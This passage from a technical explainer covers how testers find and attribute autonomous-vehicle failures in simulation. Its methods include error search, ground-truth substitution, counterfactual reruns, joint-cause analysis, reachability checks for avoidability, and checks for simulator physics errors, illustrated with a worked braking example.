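The team tried this on two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator. They had already tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples from an error model in each scenario. The search still found failures in all five. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a failure. Detections with these errors had an NDS of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors the search found scored above the 99th percentile of a real detector's results. Following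 another vehicle in the same lane was harder to disrupt, and the failure with the highest NDS there needed about 31% missed detections.

The experiment can't show how often such failures would happen on a real road. Random changes to the errors quickly reduced the share of runs that broke a rule, so each dangerous pattern seems to be isolated among many harmless ones. But the individual dangerous patterns were fairly likely under the error model, and the team had no way to add up their probabilities.

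### Measuring the effect on the decision

A more direct measure runs the planner twice, once on the true list of objects and once on the perceived list, and compares the plans. Wong and colleagues did this by comparing planned positions after three seconds. PKL (planner KL-divergence) uses a planner that gives a probability to each position the car might move to, and measures how much these probabilities differ between the two runs. Missed objects hardly affect the score if they would not change how the car drives. However, the score depends on the planner, so a missed cyclist would score zero if the planner ignored cyclists.

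In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose injecting errors at every time step and mapping which sequences of errors leave the car safe. Engineers could then derive a requirement for each situation, such as how accurately the car must locate vehicles in front of it at a busy junction. The number of combinations makes this difficult. A ten-second run with ten updates a second, five vehicles and three kinds of error per vehicle has 1,500 values to vary. They suggest considering only the vehicles most likely to collide with the car, and using a fast simulator that passes object lists straight to the planner. They give no experimental results.

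Testers can also ask where a missed object would matter before anything has gone missing. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at each point of a grid around the car and check whether the planner changes its action. With *π* for the planner, *S* for the current list of objects and *o*ₓ for a hypothetical object in state *x*, the states that matter are

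*Z*(*S*) = { *x* : *π*(*S* with *o*ₓ added) ≠ *π*(*S*) }

Their main test uses a simple braking controller with three actions: keep going, decelerate (when the car needs at least 1 m/s² to stop in time) and brake hard (at least 3.5 m/s²). Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) needs 1 m/s² to stop for a stationary object 50 metres ahead and 3.5 m/s² for one 14 metres ahead. If the car would otherwise keep going, an unseen object in its path would change the action if it is within 50 metres. If the car is already decelerating for something else, the unseen object would change the action only within 14 metres. If the car is already braking hard, no extra object can change the action.

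The method has a gap in this last case, because the car may be braking hard for an object that isn't there. Pham and colleagues therefore also check the detections on which the current action depends. To save computing power, the car first examines the whole camera image at low resolution, then uses both checks to look again at high resolution only where an object would matter or where the current action depends on one. On three collections of recorded drives, this led to the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. The second look found 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects in the three collections that required braking and that the first look had missed.

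High-resolution perception can itself be wrong, so the paper also compares braking with the human labels. It counts an episode as missed if the car never brakes during a period that requires it, and as false if the car brakes when nothing requires it. In one collection, using high resolution everywhere caught 69% of the required episodes, and only 61% of its braking episodes were justified. The selective method caught 67%, and 71% of its braking episodes were justified. These scores cover the whole chain from image to action, but they weight all missed episodes equally, however severe the harm would have been.

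### Why accuracy alone cannot settle it

In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no accuracy score for an agent's predictions can guarantee a good decision. Their result concerns *T*, the agent's assumptions about what each action leads to. They measure the error in *T* by total variation (from 0 to 1), the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed models give to any event.

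Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 49%, but the agent's model puts B at 51% and is right about A. The total variation distance between the model and the truth is only 0.02, yet the agent chooses the worse action. An error of any size can cause this reversal if the two actions' success rates are close enough.

Conversely, a model can have a total variation of 1, the maximum, and still predict the value of every policy exactly. Suppose the next state has two parts, and only the first affects the reward. The model always predicts the first part correctly and the second part incorrectly, as if a car's model predicted every movement of the traffic but always got the colour of the next car wrong.

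The reversed choice in the first case lowers the agent's success rate by only one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss when the predictions are nearly right in every situation, although the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the left-turn crash, by contrast, perception was accurate on average but wrong at a moment when the plan depended on it, and the error did not show in the average.

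The paper's practical rule is to follow a prediction only if the advantage it promises is larger than the possible error in the comparison, and otherwise to gather more evidence about the prediction. The team tested this on language-model agents that call software tools. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, succeeded in 63% of tasks on its own, 51% when it always followed the world model, and 92% with the rule. (The paper also proves that records of failures alone cannot separate a bad decision rule from a bad world model, a problem for the next section.)

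### Noticing a mismatch while the car is driving

A car on a real road has no ground truth, so it must find mismatches by comparing its sources of information. Suppose the car with the biased radar also has a camera, which correctly puts the van at 22 metres. If each sensor has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the difference between their readings should have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The actual difference is 8 metres, and its square divided by the variance is 64 / 8 = 8. This is well above the 3.84 threshold, so the comparison detects a bias that the radar's innovations alone could not reveal.

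A car with only two sensors can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree. A third sensor can identify the faulty one unless two fail in the same way, as a camera and a lidar might in fog. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends a moving average of NIS for each sensor to detect slow deterioration. If rain on the camera makes its readings erratic, the filter can raise the camera's assumed noise and rely more on the radar. If a sensor has a constant offset, the filter can estimate that too. This requires a second source of information, because a single radar reading of 30 metres could come from a van at 30 metres with no sensor offset or a van at 22 metres with an offset of 8 metres.

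Spacecraft use similar checks. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) applies NIS to single readings to catch sudden spikes, and a moving average to catch gradual drifts. Another method, which needs more computation, runs several filters in parallel on different subsets of the measurements and compares their results. *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time* found that a suitable test on one filter's innovations needs less computation than the parallel filters, and that its performance approaches theirs as the number of overlapping measurements grows.

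In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) look for a way to diagnose faults without costly extra sensors. Their simulated spacecraft navigates around an asteroid with one camera. Its software computes six simple measures from the images and the estimated motion, such as the number of recognisable features, how many stay still between frames, and how sharp they are. It predicts what these measures would be under each possible fault, given the craft's position and motion, and then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault. The craft can also turn slightly, in whichever way makes the predictions differ most between faults.

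Han and colleagues tested three faults: a scene that moves too fast, a damaged lens and poor lighting. Every method, including fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose its own movements succeeded in all three cases when the faults were mild. The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is one of these three. Any other fault would look like one of them or like a healthy camera.

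Simulators are useful for testing these monitors because testers know when a warning should have come. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the dangerous event as an error larger than the task can tolerate, while the system still presents its estimate as usable and gives no effective warning within the longest acceptable delay. If the tolerance is 5 metres, both cars that misplace the van by 8 metres need a warning, including the one whose NEES of 2.56 is within the bound. Testers can count these events directly, but they need many runs. If 1,000 independent runs contain none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

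## How can testers show that a false belief caused a failure?

The log of a simulated crash usually contains many mismatches between the agent's beliefs and the ground truth, and most of them may have had no effect on the outcome. Blaming the earliest mismatch is unreliable because a later stage may have compensated for it. *SETA* (2026), a paper on systems that combine several AI components, warns that the first component to fail in a sequence may not be the one at fault.

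Testers can check whether a false belief caused a crash by replacing the agent's estimate with the true value and running the same scenario again in the simulator. This is called ground-truth substitution, and it is one kind of counterfactual rerun, a repeat of a test with one thing changed. If the crash disappears and everything else stayed the same, the false estimate was a cause. Testers need to rerun the scenario rather than just edit the log, because a car that brakes earlier receives different observations from then on.

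### Five runs of one braking test

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s², so it predicts a stopping distance of 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. Its planner brakes as hard as possible when the believed gap equals the predicted stopping distance plus 5 metres, which here is 30 metres. The car never steers. If the true gap is *g* when braking starts and the true deceleration is *a*, the car hits the obstacle at

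*v* = √(20² − 2*ag*)

or stops in time if 2*ag* is at least 400. The table gives the result of five runs, and of reruns with the true range (the distance to the obstacle), the true grip, or both.

| Run | What is wrong | As driven | With true range | With true grip | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Stops 5 m short | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| B | Range overestimated by 8 m | Hits at 6.9 m/s | Stops | Hits at 6.9 m/s | Stops |
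| C | Ice halves the braking, unknown to the car | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Stops | Stops |
| D | Obstacle appears only 15 m ahead | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Hits at 12.6 m/s |
| E | The errors of B and C together | Hits at 15.0 m/s | Hits at 12.6 m/s | Hits at 4.9 m/s | Stops |

In run B, the car believes the gap is 30 metres when it is 22, so it starts braking 3 metres too late to stop. Giving the car the true range prevents the crash. Giving it the true grip changes nothing, since it was already right about grip. Engineers should look at the range sensor or the software that reads it.

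In run C, the car brakes at the right distance for a dry road, but it needs 50 metres to stop on ice. When given the true grip value, it starts braking at 55 metres and stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. This works only if the car can detect the obstacle from 55 metres away. If a bend hides the obstacle until 45 metres, the car brakes there and still hits it at 6.3 m/s. In that case, the false belief about grip made the crash worse, but correcting it would not prevent the crash, because the car was going too fast for the distance it could see.

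Runs C and D have the same impact speed, so a tester who had only the impact speeds could not tell a false belief from a lack of room to brake. In run D, the car's beliefs are right from the moment the obstacle appears, and it brakes at once, but it has 15 metres and needs 25 to stop. The next section, on avoidability, covers whether steering or a lower speed could have prevented the crash.

A careless substitution can give the wrong answer. Suppose the obstacle in Run D had been behind a hedge all along, and the testers gave the planner the simulator's complete list of objects. The car would brake at 30 metres and avoid the crash, so the testers would wrongly blame perception for missing an object that no sensor could have detected. Testers can avoid this error by substituting only what a perfect sensor in the same position would have reported.

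Testers also need to keep the original timing. If the car's range readings normally arrive 100 milliseconds late but the substitute arrives at once, the rerun corrects the delay as well as the range. The delay matters because the car travels 2 metres in that time. To test the effect of the range error alone, testers should deliver the true value with the usual delay.

### Finding the component and the moment

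A real driving system makes far more than two estimates. Apollo's components exchange more than 100 messages a second, and any of them might be responsible for a crash. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated the search. They could not simply delete a suspect message, because the next component needs it as input. They built idealised substitutes instead, which supply the output that a faultless component would have produced:

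- for perception, the simulator's true list of objects;
- for prediction, the paths that the scenario had already fixed for other road users;
- for localisation, the car's true position;
- for control, a shortcut that moves the car exactly along its planned path.

The planner has no substitute. The team knew of no planner that always finds the best path in the time available, and anyone who had one would not need to test another. The algorithm therefore treats the planner separately:

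1. Replace all the other components at once and rerun the scenario. If the car still breaks the rule, blame the planner, and report the first planned path that breaks a rule.
2. Otherwise, replace one component at a time for the whole run. Blame the one whose replacement prevents the failure.
3. Search that component's messages for the last point at which a switch to ideal output still prevents the failure.

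The third step uses binary search. The tool switches to ideal output halfway through the run. If that prevents the crash, the tool tries a later switch point, and if not, an earlier one. Each rerun halves the remaining stretch, so about ten reruns are enough for 1,000 messages.

Suppose the range in run B has been 8 metres too long since the obstacle came into view 100 metres away. The car can still stop if it receives the true range before the gap shrinks to 25 metres. The search therefore ends at the message from about 25 metres, the last chance to prevent the crash. The error began several seconds earlier, so an engineer looking for its origin has to work backwards from that message.

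Two runs of Apollo never match exactly, so a message from the first run may have no exact counterpart in the second. Wan and colleagues grouped messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration, and treated messages in the same group as equivalent. (The next section covers the effects of such randomness.)

They tested the tool on eight real bugs, six reconstructed from Apollo's public record of code changes and two from earlier research. For each bug, it identified the right component and message in 2 to 17 minutes. However, seven of the eight bugs were in the planner, so they mainly tested the first step. To test the other steps more fully, the team injected 40 faults into the five components. The tool found the right component for all 40 and the right message for 39. For the remaining one, a control fault, it was off by less than a second.

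The substitute for control moves the car along the planned path whatever the surface. In run C, that path stops the car within 25 metres, so with the substitute the car would stop there as if the ice were gone. The algorithm would rule out the planner in step 1 and identify control as the cause in step 2, even though the controller braked as hard as the road allowed and the planner made the false assumption about grip. An idealised substitute should replace the agent's beliefs without changing the world.

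### When two errors share the blame

In run E, the algorithm finishes without identifying a component. The car stops when every substitute is in place, so step 1 rules out the planner as the cause. In step 2, no single replacement prevents the crash. The car still crashes at 12.6 m/s with only the true range and at 6.9 m/s with only ideal control.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a failure has a single cause, and argue that two causes at once are very unlikely. Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, when the automated system gives up control. The chance that a given bug causes trouble in any one mile should therefore be below 1 in 18,000, and the chance of two independent bugs doing so in the same mile would be near 1 in 18,000², or 1 in 324 million.

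This argument is weak for false beliefs because disengagements are a count of failures, and many errors never cause a failure by themselves. A range error of 3 metres could be present all day without causing a failure if the planner keeps a 5-metre margin. Errors are also often related, since one snowstorm can both cover a radar and freeze the road.

Later tools have the same restriction. *MoDitector* (2025) searches for crashes caused by a chosen module. It counts a crash only if exactly one module failed beforehand, so it leaves many crashes unassigned. Supplying ground truth for a single module might still have restored normal driving in some of those cases. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also lists the single-module assumption as a limitation of current tools, although it describes multiple causes as statistically rare.

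Joint causes were common in an experiment with language-model agents. *AUDITA* (2026) studied teams in which some agents solved maths problems and another combined their answers. The researchers injected faults and replayed the cases to confirm the causes. They expected very few of the single-fault incidents to have joint causes, but a solver and the combining agent jointly caused 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 harmful outcomes in the three sets of cases. The result depends on the paper's definition of blame, which takes account of each agent's assigned duties. It may also be typical of systems in which one component is supposed to check the others. Driving software has some of that structure, because a planner can allow for a doubtful detection or fail to do so.

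*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for describing joint causes. It examines simulated cars that hit obstacles on a crowded track, to find which obstacles were responsible. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents the crash. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 could take its place, but removing both 1 and 3 did.

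The same definitions work for false beliefs. In run E, the range error alone is sufficient for a crash, as run B shows, and so is the grip error alone, as run C shows. The only necessary explanation contains both errors. Yaacov and colleagues also measure an item's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes it. The range error scores 1 in run B, and both errors score ½ in run E.

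The measure doesn't reflect severity. In run E, giving the agent the true grip value cuts the impact speed from 15.0 to 4.9 m/s, while giving it the true range cuts the speed only to 12.6 m/s, so an engineer with time for one repair should start with grip.

In the opposite case, two small errors cause a crash only when combined. Suppose the car overestimates the range by 3 metres, and its worn brakes slow it at 7 m/s² when it assumes 8. With only the range error, it has 27 metres to stop in and needs 25. With only the worn brakes, it has 30 and needs 28.6. With both, it has 27 and needs 28.6, so it hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s. Correcting either belief prevents this crash. The algorithm of Wan and colleagues tests perception first, so it would attribute the crash to perception and end its search, and the engineers would not learn about the brakes.

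Errors can also cancel out. If a car overestimates the range by 8 metres but assumes that it can brake at only 6 m/s², it starts braking at a true gap of 30.3 metres and stops safely. Correcting only the braking assumption turns this pass into the failure in run B. Testers who substitute ground truth only in failed runs will miss such pairs, and engineers who fix only one error may cause a crash.

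Testing every combination is the reliable way to find joint causes, but the number of combinations doubles with each added suspect estimate. Six estimates need at most 64 runs, and ten need up to 1,024. On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues first tried 50 random removals, then concentrated on the obstacles that seemed most responsible. Their method took between 52 and 2,305 runs, depending on the track, compared with 159 to 3,169 for a search through the combinations in order of size. It was faster in every setting, though often not by much on the harder tracks.

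### Did the car already have the right information?

Ground-truth substitution shows that a better estimate would have prevented a crash, but not whether the car could have made that estimate from its own sensors. Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a more limited substitution to find out in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*. They tested Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that fuses camera and radar readings to locate the vehicle ahead.

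In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in front of the car from the right. The cyclist was 2.9 metres away and the radar reported 3.9, but the camera's detection confidence was almost zero. Openpilot's default fusion rule mostly ignores a vehicle unless the camera's confidence is above 50%, so the car kept accelerating. In another crash, the camera's confidence that a car was blocking the road was 49.9%, so the system discarded an accurate radar reading.

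For each crash, the team reran roughly the last 2.5 seconds with "best-sensor fusion", which uses the simulator's ground truth to pick the most accurate sensor reading at all times. The planner still receives only what the car's sensors reported. If the crash no longer happens, the car had good enough information and the fusion step discarded it.

Suppose that in run B the radar puts the obstacle at 30 metres and the camera correctly puts it at 22. Best-sensor fusion uses the camera's reading, and the car stops. If both sensors read 30, best-sensor fusion changes nothing, but substituting the true range would still prevent the crash. Engineers can therefore run both substitutions to find out whether to repair the fusion rule or the sensors.

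A crash can also disappear because the rerun differed in some other way. Zhong and colleagues found that communication delays between the simulator and Openpilot could change the outcome, so they ran the two programs in lockstep. They repeated 100 runs with a crash and 100 without, and all 200 had the same outcome as before. This makes it much more likely that the change of fusion method, rather than chance, prevented the crashes.

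The team argues that the test produces no false positives when other influences are held constant, but it can miss real fusion errors. Suppose the camera reads 7 metres too long and the radar 8 metres too short. Best-sensor fusion picks the camera, and the car crashes at 5.7 m/s in the conditions of run B. The test would then clear the fusion rule, even though a simple average of the two readings would be only half a metre out and the car would stop.

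The positive results are also open to objection, because a real car can't determine which of its sensors is closest to the truth. A crash that best-sensor fusion prevents might therefore still be beyond any practical method. The team partly answered this by writing an improved fusion method that uses no ground truth and tracks vehicles moving towards the car's lane. It prevented 137 of 182 distinct fusion errors, with rates from 50% to 86% across the four test settings. The team tried it only on crashes already found, so the figures don't show whether it would cause new ones.

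### Changing the scene and the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for the cause of a crash without giving the car any true values. The tool replays the accident and searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents it, such as moving or removing another vehicle. This identifies the object that triggered the accident and produces a similar run without an accident. The tool compares the messages in the two runs to find the module that first behaved differently. It then restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The Apollo driving software has 1,114 settings, and limiting the search to one module leaves fewer than a fifth of them, whereas a search without this limit found nothing in 12 hours.

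In one type of accident, Apollo collided with a car moving at 0.98 m/s. Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary, so it predicted that the car would stay put. There was no collision when the other car moved at 1.2 m/s, or when the threshold was lowered to 0.5 m/s. The threshold was a false assumption that such slow cars don't move, so changing it was close to a ground-truth substitution.

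Changing other settings only hides a false belief. LAV, a research driving system, stopped in a roundabout because its software partly mistook a red truck for a red traffic light. The software estimated a probability of about 20% that the car should brake, and it braked at anything above 10%. Raising the threshold prevented the stop but didn't correct the mistake about the truck. For an accident in which LAV obeyed the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the same threshold to 90%. The car might then drive through a real red light if the software estimated an 80% probability that it should brake. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the car completed more of them than before. But variations on the same accidents are unlikely to include many situations where a high threshold would be dangerous. Their paper says that ROCAS can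 help fine-tune settings but not fix them.

ROCAS studied 144 accidents of twelve types and found a setting that prevented the accident in ten of those types. In one of the remaining two, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or from behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered off the road. No setting caused either type, which makes them similar to run D.

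### Ground truth across a whole benchmark

Testers can also replace a system's beliefs with ground truth across a large set of scenarios to find out which part of the system limits its performance. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a safety layer around an existing driving model. The layer uses its own detectors to build a description of the scene, then checks each path the driving model proposes against that description. If the layer rejects every path, a vision-language model picks another manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle.

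The researchers tested it on Fail2Drive, a set of unusual driving situations in the CARLA simulator, and then replaced the layer's description of the scene with the simulator's. The share of successful routes rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, and collisions fell from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. They conclude that perception is the main remaining bottleneck.

The numbers support the slightly weaker claim that false beliefs about the scene account for about two-fifths of the failures, since the car failed on 16.6% of routes with its own description and on 9.7% with the true one. Perception may still be the largest single cause if the remaining failures have several different causes. Its share may also be larger than two-fifths, because only the safety layer received the true description. The driving model still relied on its own reading of the camera images, including any errors it made.

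Collisions are harder to attribute to perception. Without the recovery manoeuvres, the car had 0.050 collisions per route but succeeded on only 74.0% of routes. The manoeuvres help the car get past blockages, where it is more likely to hit something. Even when given the true scene, the car with manoeuvres collided more than twice as often as the car without them, so part of the risk comes from attempting the manoeuvres.

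A rise in the average also doesn't show what caused any particular crash. Some routes may have gone from success to failure when the scene became accurate, as in the example where two errors cancel out. To explain one crash, testers need to compare the two versions on that route.

### What records alone cannot settle

Engineers often have only a recording of a failure and no way to repeat it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for heavy vehicles that uses only the recording of an incident, because tools such as ROCAS need a scenario they can replay. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a similar method, which checks each suspected module against data from the run and selects the one that best explains the failure, even if another module behaved abnormally first. Such methods find the most plausible explanation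 but don't test it by removing the suspected cause.

The cause of a failure can be hard to identify even from complete records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. The best automated method correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

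More records of the same kind may not help. Zhu and colleagues, whose rule for trusting a world model appeared in the previous section, also prove that records of an agent's own behaviour cannot in general divide the blame for a loss between its decision rule and its world model. To state this exactly, they define three scores, each an average over many runs in the true world. *J*ₘₐₓ is the best score that any available policy could achieve. *J*(*π̂*) is the score of the agent as it is, using its own world model. *J*(*π*°) is the score of the same decision rule when it plans with a perfect model of the world. The total loss *R* then has two parts:

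*R* = *J*ₘₐₓ − *J*(*π̂*) = *A* + *W*

*A* = *J*ₘₐₓ − *J*(*π*°)

*W* = *J*(*π*°) − *J*(*π̂*)

*A* is the loss that would remain even with a perfect world model, so it is due to the decision rule. *W* is the effect of the agent's own world model on the loss. It can be negative, because a wrong model sometimes leads a limited decision rule to a better choice.

The proof uses a world with two steps. In driving terms, suppose a car is behind a broken-down truck. In the first step it can wait, pass on the left or pass on the right, and in the second it scores 1 if it got through and 0 otherwise. Waiting never works, passing on the left works with probability *p*, and passing on the right always works. The car's world model wrongly predicts that every action will fail. Its decision rule is also flawed because it compares only waiting and passing on the left, and waits if they look equally good.

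The car therefore always waits and scores 0, when the best possible score is 1. With a perfect world model, the same rule would pass on the left and score *p*. So the world model causes *W* = *p* of the loss, and the decision rule causes the other *A* = 1 − *p* because it never considers passing on the right. The world model causes the entire loss if passing on the left always works, and none of it if passing on the left never works. At *p* = 0.7, *W* is 0.7 and *A* is 0.3.

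The records are identical in all these cases. The car waits, nothing happens, and it scores 0, as its world model predicted. Even a million such runs contain no information about *p*, because the car never tries the left. Even if the analyst knows the decision rule and the world model completely, any method of estimating *A* has an expected error of at least ½ for some value of *p*, so no method has a lower worst-case expected error than always answering ½. If the analyst knows that *p* is either 0 or 1 and has to say which, they can do no better than toss a coin.

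Testers can still identify the cause of some failures despite the theorem. In run B, a log that includes the true gap is enough to show that the false belief caused the failure, because anyone who knows the planner's rule and the car's braking can work out that the car would have stopped with the correct range. The cause is harder to establish when it depends on what would have happened after an action that the agent never took.

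A simulator can supply that missing information, since testers can make the car pass on the left and see what happens. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on 400 pairs of small artificial worlds. The two worlds in each pair had the same world model and the same records but differed in the effect of one untried action. Attributions based on the records alone were right 50.25% of the time, about the same as guessing. With targeted trials of the untried action, they were right every time.

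To measure *A* and *W* in a world with random outcomes, testers need three sets of runs. One uses the agent as it is, one uses the same decision rule with the true world in place of the agent's model, and one uses the best reference policy testers can build. If scores range from 0 to 1 and each set has 1,000 independent runs, the estimate of *W* will be within about 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. Halving that error takes four times as many runs. The estimate of *A* has an extra error equal to the gap between the reference policy and the best possible one. Wan and colleagues met this difficulty when they could not build an ideal planner. Testers would need a perfect planner to measure all the planner's own shortcomings, but they can measure the effect of false beliefs without one.

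The braking example has no randomness, so one rerun is enough. A run scores 1 if the car stops in time and 0 if it crashes. In runs B, C and E, the car stops when its beliefs are correct, so *W* is 1 and *A* is 0. In run D, if braking is the only option, even the best policy scores 0, so there is no loss to divide. For run E, the decomposition attributes the whole crash to the world model but doesn't separate the errors within it. Testers still have to substitute the correct range and grip separately and together to find out that both were wrong and that correcting either one alone doesn't prevent the crash.

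## When is physics or the simulator to blame?

In run D of the braking example, an obstacle appeared 15 metres ahead of a car that needed 25 metres to stop, and the car still crashed when its beliefs were corrected. Physics may have left the car no safe action, in which case a real car in the same position would have crashed too. Or the simulator may have computed the wrong outcome, for instance because its road has less grip than the road it represents. In that case engineers have to repair the simulator, and the crash is not evidence about the car.

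### Looking for a safe action

The quickest check is to compare the stopping distance, including the distance the car covers before it reacts, with the distance to the obstacle when the car could first have detected it. If the stopping distance is longer, braking cannot prevent the crash. The car in run D reacts at once and brakes at 8 m/s². It could have stopped in time from 56 km/h, but not from its actual speed of 72 km/h.

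The car might still have avoided the obstacle by steering. To move *y* metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of *a*, a car at speed *v* needs √(2*y*/*a*) seconds and covers *v*√(2*y*/*a*) metres of road. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in any direction and the car has to move over by 2 metres, it needs 14.1 metres at 72 km/h, so it would just miss an obstacle 15 metres ahead. If the steering takes a tenth of a second to respond, the car needs 16.1 metres and hits the obstacle. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed and swerving distance only in proportion to it, so with these figures swerving takes less room than braking above about 41 km/h.

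A car can also brake and steer together, sharing the tyres' grip between the two, and it must not swerve into someone else. Reachability analysis covers all these options at once. It starts from the car's true state, works out every state that any action could lead to, discards the failures, and repeats:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *R*ₖ, *a* ∈ *A*, *f*(*s*, *a*) ∉ *F* }

*R*ₖ is the set of states the car could be in after *k* steps without having failed, *f* computes the next state, *A* is the set of available actions and *F* is the set of failure states. If *R*ₖ becomes empty, no sequence of actions prevents the failure. In run D without steering, this happens after 0.92 seconds, when the car reaches the obstacle even under the hardest braking.

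Positions and speeds vary continuously, so software cannot list every state the car could safely reach. It can instead compute a simpler, slightly larger set that contains them all. If that set becomes empty, the failure was certainly unavoidable in the modelled world. If some states remain, the failure may still have been unavoidable, because the car may not be able to reach them.

Testers can also search for a safe manoeuvre. Finding one proves that the failure was avoidable, but if they find none, they know only that the actions they tried all fail.

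### Why a failed search is not proof

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* presents AIProbe, a tool that compares an agent with a separate planner. AIProbe generates 10,000 combinations of environment and task in each of several simple simulated worlds. The planner searches for a solution by trying sequences of actions in the simulator and observing where they lead, without using the agent's model of the world. If the planner finds no solution to a task that the agent failed, AIProbe blames the environment instead of the agent.

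One of these worlds is a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. The standard agent failed about 6,800 of the 10,000 tasks, and AIProbe found that none of those had a safe route. Without this comparison, a tester would have counted thousands of impossible tasks against the agent. When the agent planned with a model that left out the lava, it also failed about 2,100 tasks that did have a safe route.

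The grid is small enough to search completely. Breadth-first search, which tries every route in order of length, found the same numbers of possible and impossible tasks as AIProbe's own planner. The results differed for Flappy Bird, a game about flying a bird between pipes. With 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's planner classified 817 tasks as impossible and ran out of time on 7,711, while breadth-first search classified only 20 as impossible and ran out of time on 8,569. AIProbe's planner samples actions at random and stops at a fixed depth, so it may have missed solutions to some of the 817 tasks. AIProbe is supposed to confirm such cases with breadth-first search, but that search rarely finished in time here.

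A successful search can also mislead, as careless ground-truth substitution can, because a trial-and-error planner can avoid a pedestrian whom no sensor could yet have detected. Testers can prevent this by starting the search when the danger first became detectable.

### How early could the agent have acted?

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a simple planner at a simulated intersection with two other vehicles. The planner worked from the true state of the simulation, so perception errors caused none of its 511 collisions in 60,000 tests.

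After each collision, the team rewound the simulation by two seconds and tried up to 100 combinations of the planner's settings. This prevented 241 of the collisions. For the rest, the team switched to a different driving policy, which at each step considered 30 random actions and picked the one with the lowest estimated risk. This prevented another 136. The team classed the remaining 134 as unavoidable. In some of those 134, another vehicle had left its course and driven straight at the car. A better policy might still have prevented some of the 134.

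In one of the avoidable crashes, the vehicle ahead stopped in the middle of a turn, and the planner braked, then accelerated into it. The planner had the stopped vehicle's true position but did not use it, because it considered only vehicles inside a fan-shaped area in front of the car. That area had become too narrow to include the stopped vehicle.

Nishiyama and colleagues based the two-second rewind on human reaction times, and kept it short because an earlier restart could change the whole run. But the length of the rewind can change whether a crash is classed as avoidable. On a dry road, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 72 km/h can still stop if it brakes at least 1.25 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. On ice that halves its braking, it needs 2.5 seconds. If the car never brakes, a two-second rewind makes the crash avoidable on the dry road and unavoidable on the ice.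 It would also class the icy run C as unavoidable, although the correct grip value prevents that crash. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the last moment when a safe action was still possible and the moment when the car could first have detected the danger.

### Wrong physics in the simulator

Even a proof that no action was safe applies only to the simulated world. Suppose a simulated road allows braking at 5 m/s² when the real road it represents allows 8. From 72 km/h, the car needs 40 metres to stop in the simulator and 25 on the real road. If it starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle, it crashes only in the simulator.

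The size of the time step can also change a test's result. A simple simulator might compute each new position from the speed at the start of the step. Because a braking car slows down during the step, this overestimates the stopping distance by about *v*Δ*t*/2, where *v* is the speed when braking starts and Δ*t* is the length of the step. At 72 km/h with steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that should stop in 25 metres takes 26. If it starts braking 25.5 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle when it should have stopped just in time. Using the speed at the end of the step instead gives 24 metres, so a car that should crash may pass. More accurate methods reduce the error. Testers can check whether the time step affected the verdict by halving it and seeing if the verdict changes.

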